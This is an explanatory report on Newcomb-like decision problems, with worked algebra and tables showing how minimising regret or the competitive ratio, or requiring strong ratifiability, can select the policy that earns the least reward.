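# Why Minimising Regret or Requiring Ratifiability Can Lower Reward in Newcomb-like Problems

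## What is a problem in which the payoff depends on how likely you are to choose?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions. In an ordinary decision problem, the reward depends on the action and on facts that would be the same whoever was choosing, such as tomorrow's weather or the roll of a die. In a Newcomb-like problem, the reward also depends on a prediction that somebody has already made about what the agent will do.

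Such predictions cause problems for criteria that judge a choice by comparing it with the actions the agent didn't take. The best known of these criteria is regret, which is roughly how much more the best single action would have paid. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, constructed a problem in which the way of choosing with the least regret earns the lowest reward. The competitive ratio, which makes the same comparison by dividing instead of subtracting, fails in the same way, as does ratifiability, the requirement that a choice still look best once the agent has settled on it. Following the argument requires care about exactly what the predictor predicts and what it means to say that an action nobody took "would have paid" a certain sum.

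### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the original example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if he predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

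| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main rationale for one-boxing is that one-boxers do better than two-boxers. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxers then average $990,000, while two-boxers average $11,000, which is the guaranteed $1,000 plus a 1% chance of $1,000,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

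The argument for taking both boxes is that the prediction has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in either case, so it dominates one-boxing. Those who accept this argument know that two-boxers tend to end up with less money. They reply that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who faced a perfect predictor and won the million would have done better by taking both.

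Two theories of rational choice take their names from this split. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which here means taking one box. Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the action with the best expected causal effects, which means taking both. Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the distinction in 1978, building on a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. The theories differ in which probability they use to calculate expected value. An evidential theorist uses the probability that the million is there *given that* I take one box, while a causal theorist uses the probability that it *would* be there *if* I took one box. Because my choice has no influence on the prediction, the causal theorist's probability is the same for both actions. A causal theorist who thinks it 70% likely that the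 box is full values one-boxing at $700,000 and two-boxing at $701,000, and the gap would be $1,000 at any other percentage. Philosophers still disagree about which calculation is right.

In a Newcomb-like problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an inferior act is correlated with a good state of affairs that it does nothing to bring about. The problem does not have to involve boxes or an uncanny predictor. For example, suppose two people who reason alike play a Prisoner's Dilemma from separate rooms. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each player's own cooperation is good evidence that the other is cooperating too.

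### Predicting the action and predicting the policy

So far "what the agent will do" has had a single meaning, but it can refer to either an action or a policy. An *action* is the option the agent actually takes, such as taking one box. A *policy* is the set of probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. When there are two actions, a1 and a2, a single number p, the probability of choosing a1, describes the whole policy. If a1 is one-boxing, an agent who always one-boxes has p = 1. An agent who flips a fair coin to decide has p = 1/2, although it still takes either one box or two on any given occasion.

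In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way that would surprise the predictor. In a footnote to *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out that one can model this version as a regular Markov decision process, the standard model of a learning agent's environment, in which rewards depend only on the situation and the action. In the example above, with 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000, however often the agent chooses either. A learner could therefore find out which action pays more by trying both many times and recording the averages, without any theory of prediction.

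The predictor can respond to the agent's probabilities of choosing each action. For example, the agent might be a computer program whose code the predictor has copied. He runs the copy once, with fresh random numbers, and puts the million in the opaque box if the copy one-boxes. If the program one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, regardless of what the real program goes on to do. D(a) is the average reward for action a when p is held fixed, and V(p) is the expected reward of the whole policy. D(a1), for one-boxing, is then $1,000,000 × p, and D(a2), for two-boxing, is always $1,000 more. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives V(p) = $1,000 + $999,000 × p.

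| Policy | D(a1), one box | D(a2), two boxes | V(p), expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| p = 1/2 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| p = 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

In every row, taking two boxes pays more than taking one, but the reward in the last column rises with the probability of taking one. Bell and colleagues give a version with smaller sums (10 in the opaque box, 5 in the transparent one) that has the same two features, and always one-boxing earns the most there too. In both versions, the payoff of each action depends on how likely the agent was to one-box. The predictor's accuracy also depends on this probability. He is always right about a program with p = 1 or p = 0, but right only half the time about one that flips a fair coin.

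Bell and colleagues believe this second kind of predictor is more realistic when the agent is an AI system. Such a system can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone who knows its source code can predict the distribution from which it draws its actions. Predicting the draw itself is much harder. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that an adversary would need to know the exact state of the machine as well as the code, because pseudo-random number generators depend on that state. The adversary would also need to know any external input, such as a video stream or the output of a hardware random number generator. Even so, Oesterheld and colleagues are uneasy about a theory of choice that *assumes* independent randomness, since one can imagine an agent that has none.

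Even with access to the code, it may not be feasible to extract the exact value of p from a complicated program. But one can always estimate p by running the program many times and counting how often it chooses each action. Bell and colleagues note that if the environment estimates the probabilities by sampling, the payoffs depend continuously on the policy, so a small change in p makes only a small change in each action's payoff.

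Payoffs can depend on a policy even when nobody reads the agent's code. Bell and colleagues begin with a self-driving car meant to arrive quickly while keeping the chance of a collision low. A test might have the car choose at random each morning between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving presumably does better because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. The manufacturer then sells many of these cars, all of them careful. People learn from reading about the cars and meeting them on the road that they rarely take risks. They start to cut the cars off and deny them right of way, as human drivers have reportedly already done to timid autonomous vehicles. Journeys now take much longer than the test suggested, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

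Careful driving corresponds to two-boxing in this example. It is the better action whatever the other drivers expect, but the more reliably the car drives carefully, the less favourable their expectations become. Bell and colleagues think that most real situations are only partly Newcomb-like. Most of a car's surroundings, for instance, respond only to what the car does, not to how likely it was to do it.

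### What would the other action have paid?

Take the program that always one-boxes. It has just collected $1,000,000. What would it have received for taking both boxes?

One answer holds the prediction fixed. The million is in the box, the program takes the extra thousand as well, and the total is $1,001,000. On this reading, the program fell $1,000 short. The other answer lets the prediction change with the policy. A program that takes both boxes has a different p. If it always takes both, then p = 0, the predictor's copy also takes both, and the total is $1,000. On this reading, the program did $999,000 better than the alternative. Whether "a2 would have paid more" is true therefore depends on whether the prediction is held fixed, which the sentence doesn't specify.

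Each answer is correct for a different question. The test with the randomised car keeps the other drivers' expectations fixed, so it measures what careful driving is worth on the first reading. A manufacturer deciding how the whole fleet should drive needs to know what happens after other drivers have adjusted their expectations to the fleet's behaviour.

Philosophers face a similar dilemma in the theory of conditionals, even without predictors. Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a theory that Gallow published in 2023, asks what would have happened had you chosen differently in a world with deterministic laws. It seems that no law would have been violated and that the initial conditions would have been the same. But the same laws and initial conditions lead to the same choice, so apparently one of these intuitions must be false. In Newcomb's problem, if the past would have been different, then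 the evidence the predictor used might have been different too, and with it the prediction. If instead a law would have failed at the moment of choice, the prediction would have been the same. Gallow argues that one can respect both intuitions, but Schwarz is not convinced.

The three criteria all use the reading on which the prediction stays fixed. An *untaken action's reward* will mean D(a), the reward the action would have produced if the policy, and so the prediction, had stayed the same. Bell and colleagues build this into their definitions by specifying a reward for every action under every policy, including actions the policy never takes. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined in their main theory, where a learner receives a reward only for the option it chose. They contrast this with the usual treatment of multi-armed bandits (problems in which a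 learner picks repeatedly among options with unknown rewards), where the problem fixes the reward each untaken option would have produced and researchers define rational learning in terms of those rewards. One of their aims was to do without such rewards, and they introduce D(a) only when they examine regret as a goal.

### Other things called regret

Regret here means the payoff of the best single action, with the policy held fixed, minus the policy's expected reward. It is easy to confuse with an older idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for choosing when the state of the world is unknown. Suppose a café owner must order either ice cream or soup for tomorrow. Ice cream will earn $100 if the day is warm and $20 if it is cold, while soup will earn $50 if it is warm and $40 if it is cold. Soup falls $50 short of the better order on a warm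 day, and ice cream falls $20 short on a cold day. Savage's rule is to choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, which is ice cream. A more cautious owner, who looked only at the lowest possible takings, would order soup. Savage later became less favourable to such methods, and Savage (1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school of statistics.

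The weather is independent of what the owner orders, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires the states in any adequate table of acts and outcomes to be independent of the acts. A prediction of the agent's own choice is only causally independent of the act, which does not cause the prediction but is strong evidence of it. Someone who still treats the two possible predictions as Savage's unknown states will find that one-boxing falls $1,000 short of the best act under either prediction, while two-boxing never falls short, and so will take both boxes. The predictor's reliability does not affect this result, because minimax regret does not use probabilities. Regret as defined above does use them, since p determines how likely the million is to be in the box. It compares a policy's average reward with the average reward of each action under that same policy, without searching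 for a worst case.

In this report, a program can have a large regret without feeling anything and without ever learning what reward the other action would have given. Economists and psychologists have also studied how people make choices to avoid feeling regret later, but that research is not needed here.

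## Why does minimising regret select the policy that earns least?

Research on bandit problems usually treats low regret as the mark of a rational learner. The standard requirement, Hannan consistency, is that a learner's average regret per round goes to zero in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues were proposing a different standard of rationality, and in an appendix they explain why they did not want this one. Their explanation uses a small variant of Newcomb's problem with two actions, whose payoffs are

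D(a1) = 1/4 + p/2

D(a2) = D(a1) + p/4

where p is, as before, the probability that the agent chooses a1. The payoffs are small numbers because every reward in their theory lies between 0 and 1. Action a1 corresponds to taking one box and a2 to taking both. The likelier the agent was to choose a1, the more each action pays, and a2 pays p/4 more than a1 throughout.

A predictor who runs a copy of the agent's program could produce these payoffs. Each action's payoff starts at 1/4. If the copy chooses a1, the predictor adds 1/2 to the payoff of both actions and another 1/4 to that of a2. The copy chooses a1 with probability p, so the average payoffs are the two above. Unlike the $1,000 in the transparent box, the average bonus for a2 shrinks as p falls, and an agent certain to choose a2 would get 1/4 from either action.

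### Reward, regret and ratio

As before, the expected reward is V(p) = p × D(a1) + (1 − p) × D(a2). This assumes that the agent's own random draw is independent of the prediction, which is true if the predictor has only his copy to go on. There is a shorter way to write the sum. Whatever the agent does, it gets at least D(a1), and with probability 1 − p it gets the bonus of p/4 as well:

V(p) = 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

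This expands to 1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4. Its derivative, 3/4 − p/2, falls from 3/4 at p = 0 to 1/4 at p = 1, so it is positive throughout this range. An agent therefore earns more the more likely it is to choose a1, and it earns the most, 3/4, when it chooses a1 with certainty.

Regret measures this reward against a benchmark, the payoff of the best single action. That action is a2 at every p (at p = 0 it ties with a1), so the benchmark is 1/4 + 3p/4. Subtracting the expected reward gives

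Regret = (1/4 + 3p/4) − (1/4 + 3p/4 − p²/4) = p²/4

The derivative is p/2, so regret also rises with p.

The competitive ratio divides the benchmark by the expected reward instead. After multiplying top and bottom by 4, it is

Competitive ratio = (1 + 3p) / (1 + 3p − p²)

By the quotient rule, the ratio's derivative is p(2 + 3p) / (1 + 3p − p²)², which is zero at p = 0 and positive for every larger p. Lower regret and a lower ratio are supposed to be better. Regret can't be less than 0 and the ratio can't be less than 1, because a policy's expected reward is an average over its actions, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

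| p | D(a1) | D(a2), the benchmark | V(p), expected reward | Regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

An agent that minimises either quantity chooses a2 with certainty and earns 0.25, a third of the most it could have earned. Every other policy earns more, because the expected reward rises with p throughout.

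Near p = 0, minimising regret sacrifices an especially large amount of reward for each unit of regret it avoids. Moving from p = 0 to p = 1/10 raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.3225 and the regret from 0 to 0.0025, so the gain in reward is 29 times the increase in regret. A strict minimiser of regret would still choose p = 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the two criteria would require an agent to minimise its actual reward "only to minimize the value of actions not taken". They argue that this requirement seems undesirable in this version of Newcomb's problem, but they do not claim to settle the dispute over the problem itself.

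### Why the size of the reward drops out

The result does not depend on the particular fractions in the example. Suppose that a2 pays some bonus g(p) over a1, which may vary with p but is never negative. The agent gets D(a1) in any case and the bonus with probability 1 − p, while the benchmark is D(a1) plus the whole bonus:

V(p) = D(a1) + (1 − p) × g(p)

Regret = D(a1) + g(p) − V(p) = p × g(p)

D(a1) appears in both the benchmark and the reward, so it cancels, and the regret is the size of the bonus multiplied by the probability of missing it. With g(p) = p/4, this gives the p²/4 found above. As long as the bonus is positive whenever p is, the only policy without regret is p = 0, whatever the value of D(a1).

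In the appendix's problem, nearly all the reward the agent can gain comes from the part of the expected reward that cancels in the regret. That part, D(a1), rises from 1/4 to 3/4 as p goes from 0 to 1, while the rest, p(1 − p)/4, is never more than 1/16.

In a second problem, the bonus is still p/4, but the predictor penalises a1 instead of rewarding it, so D(a1) = 3/4 − p/2. The expected reward is now 3/4 − p/4 − p²/4, which falls from 3/4 at p = 0 to 1/4 at p = 1, so the best policy is to choose a2 for certain. Regret is still p²/4. Since the two problems have the same regret at every p, but the best policy in each is the worst in the other, no rule based only on regret could choose well in both.

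The competitive ratio, 1 + regret / expected reward, is slightly more informative than regret because it also depends on how much the agent earns. At p = 1 the regret is 1/4 in both problems, but the ratio is 1.33 in the original, where the agent earns 3/4, and 2 in the altered one, where it earns only 1/4. However, a policy with no regret has a ratio of exactly 1 however little it earns (provided it earns something), and no ratio can be lower. So when some policy has no regret, minimising the ratio selects the same policies as minimising regret.

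In ordinary problems there is a good reason to let the level cancel. If the café owner from the earlier example sells soup on a cold day and takes $40, it would be unfair to hold the $50 of a warm day against that order, because the owner did not choose the weather and it would have affected every available order. Comparing the order with the other orders on the same day removes the part of the result that was luck. In the appendix's problem, the comparison removes the same term, but there the term is 1/4 + p/2, which depends on the agent's choice of p rather than on luck.

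### A benchmark that no policy reaches

At p = 1 the agent earns 3/4 and the benchmark is 1, so its regret is 1/4. But no policy has an expected reward above 3/4. To average 1, an agent would have to choose a2 every time while the predictor's copy of it chose a1 every time. This combination can occur in individual runs. An agent with p = 1/2 gets it in a quarter of runs and receives 1 in each of them, but lower rewards in the other runs bring its average down to 0.5625.

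An agent that responded to its regret by always choosing a2 would not gain the missing quarter, because its copy would switch too and the payoff would be 1/4. Even when some policy can earn the benchmark, acting on regret changes the policy in the wrong direction. At p = 1/2, the benchmark is 0.625, the payoff of a2. The agent can raise its expected reward to 0.625 only by increasing p to about 0.63, which means choosing a2 less often.

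Moving from p = 1 to p = 0 lowers the benchmark from 1 to 1/4 and the reward from 3/4 to 1/4. Regret falls from 1/4 to 0 because the benchmark falls by more than the reward. To put the remark about minimising the value of actions not taken slightly more exactly, the agent lowers the value of a2 by 3/4 and, in doing so, lowers its own reward by 1/2.

Machine learning researchers had noticed something similar in repeated decisions. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) consider a player who picks an action each round and suffers a loss, which an adversary may set based on everything the player has done so far. The usual definition of regret compares the player's loss with the loss from substituting a different action in each round while keeping the player's actual history fixed. Arora and colleagues point out that if the player had chosen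 those other actions, the adversary would have reacted to them. The benchmark therefore describes a case in which the adversary responds to one series of actions while the player secretly plays another, which they call "not a feasible situation".

An algorithm can achieve low regret either by reducing its own losses or by increasing the losses of the alternatives. Suppose the adversary responds to a certain action by giving every action the maximum loss in the next round. An algorithm that keeps playing this action will lose as much as possible in each round after the first, but its regret will hardly grow, because every other action would have lost just as much in those rounds.

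One of their proofs contains an even simpler case. The first round's loss is always 0. In every later round, the loss is 1 if the player opened with a particular action and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does in that round. A player who opens with the wrong action therefore loses 1 in every later round but has no regret, because a different action in any given round would not have changed that round's loss. In the terms used above, the bonus is zero and all of the loss is in the level that cancels.

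These adversaries react to past actions, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem reacts to the probability of the present one. This difference affects how a player could learn to do better, but the benchmark is flawed in both settings because it pairs an action with an environment that would not have existed if the player had been disposed to take that action. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games (2018)* similarly argues that the standard measure of regret is meaningful against an oblivious adversary, whose choices do not depend on the player's actions, but has no natural interpretation against an adaptive one.

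The definition of regret that leads to this problem is a common one. *Search in Imperfect Information Games (2021)* calls it "external regret". In each round, the environment supplies a reward for every action, and the agent's value is the average of these rewards weighted by its probabilities. Regret is the total for the best single action minus the agent's total. For a single round, this calculation gave p²/4.

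The argument would fail under another technical definition of regret. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)* defines the regret of a policy in a Markov decision process as the optimal policy's expected return minus the policy's own expected return. In the appendix's problem, if we credit each policy with what it would actually earn, this regret is 3/4 − V(p), which is 1/2 for an agent that always chooses a2 and 0 for one that always chooses a1. Minimising this kind of regret is the same as maximising reward, so a claim that an algorithm has low regret means little here unless we know which benchmark its designers used.

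### The same calculation in dollars

With the original boxes, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing pays $1,000 more at every p, so regret is $1,000 × p. The competitive ratio is (1 + 1,000p) / (1 + 999p). Its derivative, 1 / (1 + 999p)², is positive, so the ratio also rises with p.

| Policy | Expected reward | Benchmark | Regret | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, always two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 1 |
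| p = 1/100 | $10,990 | $11,000 | $10 | 1.00091 |
| p = 1/2 | $500,500 | $501,000 | $500 | 1.000999 |
| p = 1, always one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1.001 |

An agent that minimises regret gives up $999,000 to avoid falling $1,000 short of a sum that no policy could have averaged. It therefore loses $999 for each dollar of regret it avoids. In the appendix's version, moving from p = 1 to p = 0 lowers reward by two units for each unit of regret avoided.

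This rate can get arbitrarily bad. If the opaque box held a billion dollars instead of a million, the one-boxer's regret would still be $1,000, because the box's contents appear in both payoffs being compared and cancel. The one-boxer's competitive ratio would fall to 1.000001, only slightly above the two-boxer's ratio of 1. An agent that minimises this ratio would still take both boxes and so earn almost a billion dollars less.

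The table also shows that the ratio has little to do with earnings in this problem. About nine-tenths of the ratio's total rise occurs between p = 0 and p = 1/100. From there to p = 1 it barely changes, while the expected reward grows by $989,010. The loss comes from requiring the lowest possible ratio. If the ratio only had to be low, say no more than 1.01, every policy in the table would qualify, and one could choose among them by reward.

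Philosophers have used the one-boxer's missing $1,000 to argue for taking both boxes. In *An immediate regret principle*, Pruss (2025) proposes, as a plausible principle, that a decision is irrational if merely learning that one has made it makes it immediately rational to regret not having decided differently. Someone who decides to take one box will look at the money in the transparent box and wish they had decided to take both, while someone who decides to take both has nothing to regret.

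This principle depends only on whether the agent will have regrets, not on how large they are. It would condemn one-boxing even if the transparent box held a single cent, since the agent would still have reason to wish he had taken the cent. Measuring regret as a quantity does show that the shortfall is small, but a rule of minimising regret ignores its size. Pruss also observes that in some possible stories about predictors, the chooser will have regrets whichever option he takes, so the principle would condemn every choice there.

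### What the competitive ratio was for

Computer scientists developed the competitive ratio to judge *online algorithms*, which must process each piece of input before receiving the next. The standard example is paging. A computer has a small fast memory with room for k pages of data and a large slow memory that holds everything else. When a program requests a page that is not in the fast memory, the computer has to fetch it, which counts as one fault. If the fast memory is full, the computer also has to evict another page to make room. A good algorithm evicts pages that the program will not need again soon, but it has to choose them without access to future requests.

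Suppose a fast memory starts empty, has room for two pages, and receives requests for pages A, B, C and A, in that order. A common algorithm evicts the least recently used page. It fetches A and B, evicts A to make room for C, and then has to fetch A again, for a total of four faults (fetches of a page that isn't in fast memory). An algorithm that knew all the requests in advance would have evicted B instead and had only three faults. The common algorithm therefore had 4/3 as many faults as the minimum possible.

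The competitive ratio is the worst ratio, over all inputs, of an algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) formally defines an algorithm as c-competitive if its cost on every sequence of requests is at most c times the lowest possible cost for that sequence, plus a constant. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan, who proposed judging algorithms this way, showed that evicting the least recently used page from a cache of k pages is k-competitive, and that no deterministic algorithm can achieve a smaller ratio.

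Always choosing a1 in the appendix's problem also has a competitive ratio of 4/3, but the ratio means something different there. In the paging example, the algorithm could have incurred only three faults on the same requests. It lacked only information, and a luckier guess about which page to evict would have avoided the extra fault without changing what the program requested next. The agent that always chooses a1 already knows both payoff formulas, and it has no better guess available, because an agent that always chose a2 would face different payoffs.

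Competitive analysis also considers the worst case because engineers rarely know which sequences of requests are likely. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, explain that the earlier approach was to assume some random process behind the requests and measure average performance, which made the results sensitive to the assumptions. Competitive analysis instead requires a guarantee for every sequence. Some sequences cause many faults under any algorithm, so it divides the algorithm's cost by the best achievable cost. Oesterheld and colleagues keep the division, but their agent faces a single known problem and can calculate its expected reward exactly for every p, so it has no reason to plan for the worst case.

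The benchmarks also differ in which alternatives they include. Daniely and Mansour explain that competitive analysis compares an algorithm with the best series of choices, which may differ from step to step, whereas regret compares it with the best single choice repeated throughout. In *A Tale of Two Metrics*, Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015) studied a family of problems in which the learner incurs a loss for changing its action as well as for the action itself. They proved that no algorithm can both keep its competitive ratio bounded by a constant and have regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Replacing the ratio with a difference does not remove this conflict, which comes partly from the two benchmarks and partly from whether the algorithm sees the current loss before it acts. The appendix's problem has only one decision, so the best series of choices and the best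 single choice are the same, which helps explain why regret and the ratio recommend the same policy there.

There is some precedent for using the ratio as a standard of rationality for an agent, and not only as a guarantee for an algorithm. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends (2025)* models a person who must decide how long to persist with an ambitious project that might pay off later. Without knowing the payoff date, the person chooses the time to give up that has the best competitive ratio. The paper divides the reward obtained by the best achievable reward, so higher is better. Under this convention, the ratios in the first table would be 1, 0.9 and 0.75, and the order of preference would not change. But the payoff date in that model, like the requests in paging, is unknown and does not depend on how persistent the person was likely to be.

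*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) contains the closest precedent for an input that responds to the agent. It defines an "adaptive offline adversary", who chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers and whose own cost is that of the best way to serve the finished sequence. In one of the paper's games, the possible answers come in pairs. The algorithm answers, and the adversary then makes a request. The algorithm's cost is 1 if the request is identical to its answer, a large number M if the request is the answer's partner, and something in between otherwise. The adversary requests the partner, so the algorithm's cost is M. If the algorithm had answered with the partner, its cost *on that request* would have been only 1, so the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the adversary's is M.

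This benchmark is just as unattainable as the one in Newcomb's problem. If the algorithm had given the partner, the adversary would have made a different request, and the algorithm would have paid M again. Against this adversary, though, an algorithm loses nothing by trying to minimise the ratio, because it pays the same whatever it answers. In the appendix's problem, policies earn anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so trying to minimise the ratio lowers the reward.

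## Why does requiring ratifiability lead to the same choice?

Regret and the competitive ratio are quantities, while ratifiability is a pass-or-fail test from a philosopher who wanted an evidential theory to recommend two-boxing. Yet all three lead to exactly the same policies in a large class of problems, and a few lines of algebra show why.

### Jeffrey's test

Richard Jeffrey set out a version of evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His calculation does not use the notion of causation, and Jeffrey wanted to keep it that way. But it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and he became convinced that this was a mistake.

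In the second edition (1983), Jeffrey proposed a remedy, ratificationism, which holds that a rational choice must be ratifiable. A decision is ratifiable if no alternative looks better given what you would believe once you had finally decided, including what you would believe about the prediction. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's more romantic wording of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

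The test separates deciding on an action from performing it. Suppose you have decided to take one box. The predictor will have foreseen this, so you are almost certain that the million is there. But you haven't acted yet, and taking both boxes would bring $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so the decision fails the test. If you have decided to take both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty. Taking both then brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque one brings nothing, so this decision passes. Before you decided, taking one box would have been good news about the million, but your decision has already told you whether to expect it, so only the extra $1,000 is left to compare.

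Jeffrey also applied the test to a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each serves four years, and if neither confesses, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each thinks the other will very probably do whatever he does himself. Under Jeffrey's original theory, a prisoner compares four years for confessing with one year for silence, and so should stay silent. Under the amended theory, silence fails the test because a prisoner who supposes he has decided on it expects the other to be silent too, and confessing would then spare him a year. Confession passes because a prisoner who supposes he has decided to confess expects the other to confess too, and if he stayed silent he would then serve ten years instead of four. Jeffrey wanted this answer, even though two prisoners who follow the rule serve four years each when they could have served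 one.

### What became of the remedy

According to Sobel, Jeffrey still believed in this remedy in 1981 but had given it up by the time he was finishing the second edition. He changed his mind because of a variant of the prisoners' case that Bas van Fraassen suggested. People sometimes fail to do what they have decided to do. Suppose that whatever might stop me from confessing after I had decided to confess would probably affect the other prisoner in the same way. Then, even after my decision, my silence would still be evidence of what he did. Having decided to confess, I expect four years if I do confess but only one if I end up silent, because he will probably have ended up silent too. Confession therefore fails the test and silence passes, so the rule leads to silence, the choice it was supposed to avoid.

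Sobel doubts this variant is plausible. Jeffrey's examples of what could come between a decision and an action include a cerebral haemorrhage and a truth drug given secretly, and it is unlikely that such things would always happen to both prisoners or to neither. But Sobel thinks the variant only has to be possible to refute the rule, and he adds a case of his own that he finds more natural.

A man in a cinema would love popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn to buy. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will go to the lobby if and only if this signal moves him. Since he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, it is sensible to stay in his seat. But suppose he has decided to stay. If he went after all, this would be a sign that the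 signal had moved him, and so that there was popcorn. Going therefore looks better than staying, so the decision to stay is not ratifiable. If he supposes instead that he has decided to go, he expects to find popcorn, and going again looks better. Ratificationism therefore tells him to go, even though he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

In both cases the trouble comes from what a slip between decision and action would reveal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that leaves such news out. Take the probabilities that the agent would assign to the possible states of the world on learning that it performs a given action. Then use those same probabilities to value every alternative. The action is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher value. On this definition the man's decision to stay passes after all, because he now values going by the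 probability of popcorn given that he stays, which is close to zero. (Going passes too, so the test no longer settles the matter for him.)

This repair gives up what Jeffrey had hoped for, because the definition requires a list of states that the agent's actions cannot influence, and drawing up that list takes causal judgement. Skyrms points out that anyone who has the list can find the choiceworthy action more simply by applying causal decision theory. He thinks the lasting importance of ratifiability lies in the questions it raised about how deliberation proceeds and whether rational choices have to be stable.

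The payoffs D(a1) and D(a2) already include this repair. They hold the prediction fixed, so an action that departs from the policy gives no evidence about what the predictor did. Van Fraassen's objection doesn't arise, but only because the payoffs depend on the causal distinction that Jeffrey was trying to avoid.

### Strong and weak ratifiability

Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act, which lets them apply the ratifiability test to agents that randomise. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, given that policy, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward of any action. It is *weakly ratifiable* if, given that policy, those actions all have the same expected reward, even if an action it never takes has a higher one. They consider the strong version closer to what decision theorists mean, and from here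 on "ratifiable" means strongly ratifiable.

The appendix's problem, with D(a1) = 1/4 + p/2 and D(a2) = D(a1) + p/4, gives the following results.

| Policy | D(a1) | D(a2) | Strongly ratifiable? | Weakly ratifiable? | V(p), expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | No | No | 0.5625 |
| p = 1 | 0.75 | 1 | No | Yes | 0.75 |

An agent that has settled on a1 expects a reward of 3/4 from a1 and 1 from a2, so it can't endorse its decision. An agent that has settled on a2 expects 1/4 from either action, so it has no reason to change. A policy that mixes the two isn't ratifiable either, because it sometimes chooses a1 even though the reward from a2 is p/4 higher. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to choose a2 with certainty, which gives the lowest reward of any policy.

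This result depends on the strong version of ratifiability. A policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable whatever the rewards of the alternatives, because the condition applies only to that action. Always choosing a1 is therefore weakly ratifiable, as is always taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The weak version is mainly useful for describing learners that stop exploring and so never learn the reward of the other action.

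One might object that a2 passes the strong test only through a tie. At p = 0 the two actions pay the same, and an agent that is indifferent between them could drift away from a2 without seeing any reason not to. A small fixed bonus removes the tie. Let a2 pay an additional 0.01 whatever the prediction, so that D(a2) = D(a1) + p/4 + 0.01. (The largest payoff is now 1.01, just outside the range from 0 to 1 that the appendix allows, but dividing every payoff by 1.01 would correct this.) An agent that has settled on a2 now sees 0.25 against 0.26 and strictly prefers what it has chosen. The expected reward becomes

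V(p) = 0.26 + 0.74p − p²/4

which still rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. The only ratifiable policy earns 0.26, while the best policy still earns 0.75.

In the small version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets 10p on average from one-boxing and 10p + 5 from two-boxing. Two-boxing pays 5 more whatever p is, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5, while always one-boxing earns 10.

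### Ratifiable policies are the ones with no regret

Regret and ratifiability agree in these examples because a policy is strongly ratifiable exactly when its regret is zero. To prove this, take any policy in any problem with a single decision and finitely many actions, and let D* be the highest payoff that any action has under that policy. Since the expected reward is an average of D(a) over the policy's actions, regret is the average shortfall from D*:

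Regret = average of (D* − D(a))

No action yields more than D*, so none of these shortfalls is negative, and they cannot cancel out in the average. Regret is therefore zero exactly when every action that the policy may take yields D*, which is the definition of strong ratifiability.

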